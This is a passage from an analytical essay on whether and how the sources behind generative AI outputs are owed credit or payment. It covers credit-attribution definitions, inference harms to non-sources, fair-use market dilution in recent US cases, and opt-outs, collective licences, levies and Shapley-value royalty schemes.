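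This is a good answer to the objection that the guarantee is too lenient, at least for somebody who can build such a collection, but a weaker answer to the objection that it is too strict. If a company adopted the guarantee to avoid lawsuits, its users might lose parodies and quotations they were entitled to make, which would affect them much as a stricter copyright law would.

Cohen quotes a more basic objection from Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who argue that near access-freeness misunderstands the law on access. Two authors can write the same poem independently without infringing, but someone who copied a poem can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Infringement depends on what actually happened, not on what would have happened with different data.

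Cohen accepts this as well. A developer that trained on a work had access to it, as with Dai and Gifford's low-influence pictures. In his view, near access-freeness can help only by making similar outputs rare. A company could reasonably use either guarantee to reduce the number of infringing outputs. But if a writer finds her own scene in an advertisement, proof that this was unlikely won't help the company much.

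### When a source need not be credited

All of these guarantees are meant to keep every source's influence small. In *Credit Attribution and Stable Compression*, Livni, Moran and colleagues (2024) let a few sources have any amount of influence, provided that the system names them. The owners of those works could give permission, perhaps for payment.

One definition of credit attribution has a system produce an output together with a list of credited sources. Unless a source is always on the list, the results when it is left off must have nearly the same probabilities as if the system had never had that source. The parameters ε and δ set how close the probabilities must be, as they do in differential privacy. A differentially private system is the special case in which the list is always empty, because no source influences the output enough to need credit.

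Their simplest example is a program that separates two groups of points with a straight line, placed as far as possible from both groups. Only the few points nearest the line determine its position. The program credits those points, and removing any of the others doesn't move the line.

They also proved that such lists can be short. For a broad class of problems that involve sorting things into two categories, a system can learn from $n$ examples while crediting a number of them that grows only with the logarithm of $n$. The uncredited examples have no influence. Going from a thousand examples to a million would roughly double the list. The theorem doesn't show that anyone could make a face or a script this way. If somebody could, the company might owe credit to a few dozen of Mira's sources and none to the thousands of others.

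Whether that would be fair depends on why the others had no influence. If two of the points nearest the line are identical, the program needs to credit only one, because removing the other changes nothing. Murata and colleagues' near-duplicate characters were in almost this position. Under this definition, one artist might receive credit and payment while another who supplied practically the same thing received neither. Livni and colleagues present their definition as one basic aspect of attribution. It is a reasonable test of whether an output depends on a particular source, but it is less convincing as a rule for deciding who has earned credit or payment.

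### Whether small influence means that nothing is owed

Suppose Mira earns the company €1 million, and removing any one of her 4,000 sources would leave this amount unchanged. If the company owes each source only what it would have lost without that source, it owes all 4,000 nothing, even though without any sources Mira wouldn't exist and the company couldn't have earned the money. The company could also bring this result about deliberately by adding sources until removing any one of them wouldn't reduce its earnings.

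Adding up each person's effect when everyone else is already included can understate their combined effect. Ten people who each have a negligible effect can have a large one together. At ε = 1, the limit allows the ten to change an output's probability by a factor of about 22,000. Splitting the €1 million equally would give each source only €250, before the company took anything for its own work, but the total stays the same however many people share it.

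The company might answer that this kind of influence is normally free. Writers learn from thousands of books without paying each author for the lesson, and copyright law deliberately lets them. It could add that a source whom anyone could replace would have had very little bargaining power anyway. Both points are good reasons not to give every source a veto, and perhaps not to pay sources whose work supplied only widely shared ideas. They are less persuasive for recordings and photographs that the company copied in bulk to avoid hiring a performer. A small epsilon means that the company didn't depend on Nora in particular, but it may still have needed writers as a group.

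## Harms that do not depend on identifying a source

Step 4 of the blending argument, that a blend wrongs nobody, fails if a blend can wrong people without identifying any of its sources. A company might use what it learned from the sources against someone else, replace the sources with the blend, or earn a great deal from material it never paid for.

### Patterns used on other people

Suppose the phone company reuses the recordings behind Mira's voice to train a program that detects early signs of Parkinson's disease, which can change how people speak. The company can do this because some of the speakers have mentioned their diagnosis online. Frank, whom the company never recorded, calls to renew his contract. The program flags his voice, and the company asks him for a large deposit. Nobody could identify a speaker from the program, and it would still have flagged Frank no matter which one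 speaker the company had left out of the training data.

In 2012, Charles Duhigg reported in the *New York Times* that analysts at the American retailer Target had studied the purchases of women who had joined its baby-shower registry. The analysts found about 25 products that together predicted pregnancy, then used these to estimate how likely other customers were to be pregnant.

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, call this the "tyranny of the minority". If a few people reveal something about themselves, a company can infer it about everyone who shares their more visible traits. Mislove and colleagues (2010), in *You Are Who You Know*, inferred some attributes of Facebook users with high accuracy when only 20% had revealed theirs. Refusing to share his own data doesn't protect Frank, and neither does anonymising the speakers' data.

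Under European law, the company's conclusion about Frank is personal data, so he can ask to see it. But he can't use the GDPR to challenge the pattern behind it, because regulators deliberately exclude inferences about a population. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that even his rights over the conclusion are weak, because European courts have given people less control over what companies infer about them than over the data they provide. Wachter and Mittelstadt propose requiring companies to justify riskier inferences in advance by explaining why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are statistically reliable.

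The phone company's program could easily fail the reliability requirement. Suppose it detects 90% of people with the disease and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. If 1% of callers have the disease, about 85% of the people it flags don't have it. Even a program that detected the disease perfectly might fail the relevance requirement, because a diagnosis is a poor guide to whether someone will pay a phone bill.

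Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that individual rights are the wrong tool for this. Most data law concerns the relation between a person and the company that collects their data, but she is more interested in how that person relates to everyone else the data is informative about. A speaker who consents to the recording can't consent for Frank. Paying the speakers could make his position worse by giving them a reason to supply more recordings. Viljoen would have public institutions decide which uses of such data are acceptable, taking into account the interests of people like Frank.

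Better privacy technology wouldn't help Frank either, since even differential privacy leaves such patterns intact. *It's Not Privacy, and It's Not Fair* (Dwork and Mulligan, 2013) argues more generally that privacy controls don't address the worry that companies will sort people into groups and treat some groups worse.

The best reply to this is in Purtova's *The Law of Everything* (2018), which discusses a street of bars in Eindhoven where the city collected data, including the weather, to predict and prevent trouble. She argues that even the rainfall could count as personal data under the European definition, because the purpose was to influence how visitors behaved. If the definition keeps expanding, nearly all information will be personal, and nobody will be able to comply with duties designed for files on individuals. Treating every pattern as the personal data of everyone it fits would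 have the same result. Frank's doctor also relies on patterns learned from other patients, as he would want her to.

This is a good reason not to stretch the identifiability test, but it doesn't justify step 4. Purtova herself would rather regulate the harms that information causes than keep asking which information is personal. Some laws already do this. Since 2008, a US statute has barred health insurers from setting premiums, and employers from making hiring decisions, based on genetic information, no matter whose DNA revealed the pattern. A similar rule could bar phone companies from setting deposits by guessing at a caller's health. It would protect Frank without giving the speakers any rights over the program.

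### Competing with the people it was made from

Firms that used to hire Nora may stop if the company's software writes comedy cheaply enough, even if no line resembles hers. US copyright law might take this harm into account through fair use, a defence that excuses some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work copied, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

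In an early version of a report on AI training, published in May 2025, the US Copyright Office argued that the fourth fair use factor should include market dilution, meaning that AI outputs may crowd out the works a developer trained on even without copying them. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer human-written ones. The Office acknowledged that this argument was untested. It also thought the fourth factor might take account of style, which copyright doesn't protect, because imitating a creator's style could harm the creator's market.

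A month later, Judge Vince Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, developed the theory at length. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries and using them to train its Llama language models. He considered three ways in which this might have hurt their sales or income:

- **Copies.** Neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract them.
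- **Lost licence fees.** The authors said Meta should have paid to train on their books. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because anyone who copies without paying has, by definition, not paid a fee.
- **Dilution.** A model that can write endless books may take sales from the books it learned from, or make them harder to find.

He thought dilution would affect some authors much more than others. Readers would keep buying Agatha Christie's books, but a flood of AI-generated mysteries could stop the next Christie from getting noticed. He thought gardening guides and news articles were more vulnerable than novels, and memoirs less so, because people read a memoir for its author.

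He would measure the harm by comparing the market with what it would be if developers had trained their models without copyrighted books. A comparison with a world that had no language models at all would overstate the harm from copying. His comparison removes all the copyrighted books at once, whereas Dai and Gifford removed one source at a time, as differential privacy also does. Nora would therefore need to show that the company copied her scripts and that copying of this kind threatens the market for them, but not that the model depended on her. In terms of the four questions about Mira's voice, Nora's claim would depend on membership instead of recognition.

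The thirteen authors still lost, because they had hardly mentioned dilution. Meta's expert found no discernible effect on their sales after the release of Llama 3. The authors offered no evidence that Llama could write competing books, that such books would take sales from theirs in particular, or that a model trained without copyrighted books would do less damage. Chhabria nevertheless predicted that authors with better evidence would often win. Mass Law Blog calls the proof he demands "nothing short of monumental". Chakrabarty and colleagues later found that readers often preferred fine-tuned models' imitations to human ones. This would help with part of that proof, but they measured preferences between short passages, and sales of books could be quite different.

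### How the theory has fared

Other judges haven't adopted Chhabria's theory so far. Two days before his ruling, Judge William Alsup dismissed the same concern in a case against Anthropic. Alsup compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also produces competing works. Chhabria replied that the two are different because a model lets one person generate countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time.

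In September 2026 the US Justice Department told the court handling the main lawsuits against OpenAI that the theory is "deeply flawed". Its two reasons were that courts should judge training separately from what people later do with the model, and that a new work in the same genre doesn't cause the kind of market harm that the fourth factor covers (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). The department also pointed out that Chhabria's discussion wasn't necessary to his decision (Sag 2026, *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*), so other courts are free to ignore it.

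The first federal appeals ruling on AI training came on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. ROSS, a start-up, had trained a search engine for lawyers on summaries of points of law from Westlaw, a legal database. The search engine showed users only passages from public court opinions, so its answers contained none of Westlaw's writing. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) nevertheless held for the court that the training wasn't fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the summaries for a very similar purpose.

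This is a serious problem for the view that an output must resemble the original to cause harm that matters in law. But the case differs greatly from Mira's. ROSS took summaries from one company and set out to replace that company's product, and its system didn't generate new text. A model trained on the work of thousands of writers competes a little with each of them, though perhaps not directly with any.

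In October 2026 a Californian judge considered something closer to a blend, at a hearing in a dispute over Anthropic's training on song lyrics. According to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*, she suggested, without ruling, that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue.

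The OpenAI lawsuits may produce the next important decision. Outside groups have filed 56 briefs, and at least 44 discuss dilution (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

### Whether competition is a wrong

People have always learned from their predecessors and then competed with them. Nora learned to write comedy from other people's scripts, and she has probably taken jobs that would otherwise have gone to those writers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the groups that Kang describes, argues that if readers choose AI-assisted romances over *Bridgerton*, copyright law gives its author no right to stop them. The Authors Alliance calls dilution "ordinary competition" and warns that a legal rule made for AI will end up applying to other things too.

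Chhabria's answer about scale explains why the harm could be large, but factories and photography also replaced skilled workers on a large scale, and the workers usually had no legal right to prevent it. He has a better answer in the structure of fair use, which is a defence that only someone who has copied needs. A novelist who reads a hundred romances and writes another hasn't copied anything, so no court will ask what her book does to the market. If a company has copied a hundred thousand books, it seems reasonable to consider what the copying will do to their authors before excusing it. Requiring copying also limits the rule's reach, although it might still cover a scholar who copies novels in bulk to study them.

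His comparison also separates two complaints that actors have made together about Tilly Norwood, unpaid use and lost work. Suppose the phone company deleted Mira, paid 4,000 volunteers €20 each for their photographs, and built an equally good presenter for €80,000. Nobody's face would have been used without pay, but the actress who would have had the job would still be out of work. Her loss comes almost entirely from automation, so she would gain more from her union's right to bargain over synthetic performers than from any right over photographs. Good comedy scripts are much harder to replace with volunteers' work, so copying may well account for more of Nora's loss.

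### Many small takings

Even if Mira replaced nobody, her sources could object that the company got something valuable from them without paying for it. On this argument, the company owes the group a fair payment, even if it didn't need any particular member.

The word "taking" is the argument's weak point, because the company left Mira's sources with everything they had before. A bank clerk who moves one cent out of each of a million accounts, by contrast, leaves a million people a cent poorer. People often profit from others without owing them anything, as a café does when it opens next to a popular theatre. The sources therefore need some further reason why the company should pay them for this benefit.

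Writers and performers have a fairly good case for payment. They make their material for sale, and companies would pay for at least some of it if they had to. Chhabria wrote that Meta was willing to license books for training but found it too difficult to organise. Someone whose holiday photograph was used to make Mira's face has a weaker case, because they didn't take the photograph to sell it and the company could have used almost anyone else's. They may still object to the use, but then they would probably rather have a right to refuse than a few cents.

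Courts can deal with many modest claims when each person can show that the company copied their work. Judge Alsup found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but he didn't excuse Anthropic's library of pirated ones. The company then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. *Training on Trial* (2026) describes the settlement as one of the largest in US copyright litigation. No author had to show that the model's outputs resembled their book or depended on it. However, the payments were for piracy, so they don't establish that companies owe authors for training itself.

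Deciding who is owed what is harder when some sources matter more than others. Suppose a script needs jokes and a plot. Nora and Omar write interchangeable jokes, and only Petra can write the plot. The script earns €900 if it combines Petra's plot with jokes from either Nora or Omar, and nothing otherwise.

| | Loss if only this person left | Equal split | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | €0 | €300 | €150 |
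| Omar | €0 | €300 | €150 |
| Petra | €900 | €300 | €600 |

The last column uses a method from game theory. Imagine the three joining in every possible order, and credit each person with what they add on arrival. If $B$ is the set of people who arrived before person $i$, and $v$ is what a set of people can earn together, then person $i$'s share is

$$\phi_i = \text{average over all orders of } \big[v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)\big]$$

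Petra's arrival completes the script in four of the six orders, and Nora's and Omar's in one each. Wang and colleagues (2024) propose dividing royalties this way in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*.

Unlike the first column, the Shapley value gives replaceable people something. But if the company had never collected Omar's jokes, Nora and Petra would have received €450 each. Adding Omar costs Nora €300 and gives Petra €150 more, although neither woman's work has changed. A company could reduce what it owes an expensive writer by collecting work from her imitators. No formula can determine whether Nora deserves less because somebody else can do what she does.

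### Asking the sources first

Some rules would protect or pay sources without requiring anyone to identify them in the output, but these rules wouldn't help Frank because he isn't a source.

The simplest of them applies when a company collects its material. EU copyright law lets rightsholders opt out of commercial text and data mining, and the EU's AI Act expects developers who offer general-purpose models in Europe to respect those choices wherever they train. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this position with the American government's. Nora can opt out if she owns her scripts and knows about the rule, but a fan's copy of a script may carry no notice. American law gives such notices less force. The publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI for ignoring robots.txt, a file websites use to ask automated programs to stay away from certain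 pages, and the court dismissed that claim because these instructions are "merely requests".

A rule that required consent in advance would put the work on the company instead. It would also cover the people in the photographs, who often don't own the copyright in them. The company would need thousands of separate agreements, which would be manageable for Mira but not for a model trained on much of the internet. Companies would be tempted to ask for permission in very general terms, but a speaker who agrees to "product development" has hardly considered Mira, let alone the test for Parkinson's disease. A post on the law blog Balkinization (2018) criticises American rules on medical research for allowing this kind of "broad consent", which it calls a workaround to informed consent.

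Refusing may also achieve little. If Nora opts out and Omar doesn't, the company still gets the jokes. Nora keeps her scripts out of the model, but she gives up any payment and still faces much the same competition.

### Collective licences and levies

Musicians solved part of this problem long ago with collecting societies. A radio station pays a society such as ASCAP, which passes the money on to songwriters, so the station doesn't have to negotiate with each of them. In the Nordic countries, a society that represents enough of a profession can also license work by non-members, who can usually opt out.

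A licence of this kind could cover Mira's scriptwriters fairly well. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, says that robust markets for AI training licences already exist. Sag answers that the deals in the headlines cover a tiny fraction of what leading models need, and that a system like ASCAP's can handle millions of rights but not billions. Both could be right, because Mira's scripts have a few thousand authors, many of whom belong to a union or guild, while an image generator may learn from a billion pictures by people nobody can find. Dividing €100 million equally among a billion pictures would pay ten cents for each, less than the cost of sending the money.

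A levy avoids this problem because it doesn't pay for each use separately. Many European countries add a small charge to phones, discs or other products that people use to copy music and films for themselves. Nobody knows what each buyer copied, so collecting societies divide the money using estimates. In *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, Senftleben (2023) proposes a levy on AI systems whose output can replace human work, and would use the money to support human authors.

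This could cover Nora even if nobody could prove that the company had used her scripts. But it would be only roughly fair. Most of the money might go to established members of the societies, and probably none to the people in the photographs. Nobody could refuse to take part, and developers would pass some of the cost on to their users.

The Justice Department also argues that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees. That is a good objection to large upfront payments, but a much weaker one to a levy set as a percentage of revenue, because a start-up with no revenue would owe nothing.

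### Estimating each source's share

Music companies are also trying to measure who contributed to an output. In September 2025 the Swedish collecting society STIM introduced a licence that requires AI music services to use attribution software, so that it can pay songwriters according to their estimated influence. This method suits music because the catalogue is limited and the society already knows whom to pay, but it would not work for a billion photographs with unknown owners.

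The software's designers have to choose what counts as a share. In the pitch example, a program that measures resemblance would give the largest share to Eva, while one that measures influence would give it to Dana, whom no listener would recognise. Livni and colleagues' definition of credit could leave out anyone another source could replace.

People could also manipulate either measure once money depends on it. A songwriter could upload a hundred slight variations of one song to make a match more likely, and a company could choose whichever program gives the lowest total. Ordinary songwriters couldn't check the result without access to the model, and even then they would need to agree on the definition first. Equal payments to everyone in a licensed catalogue would be cheaper and easier to check, but they would give Nora the same amount as someone whose only script the model barely used.
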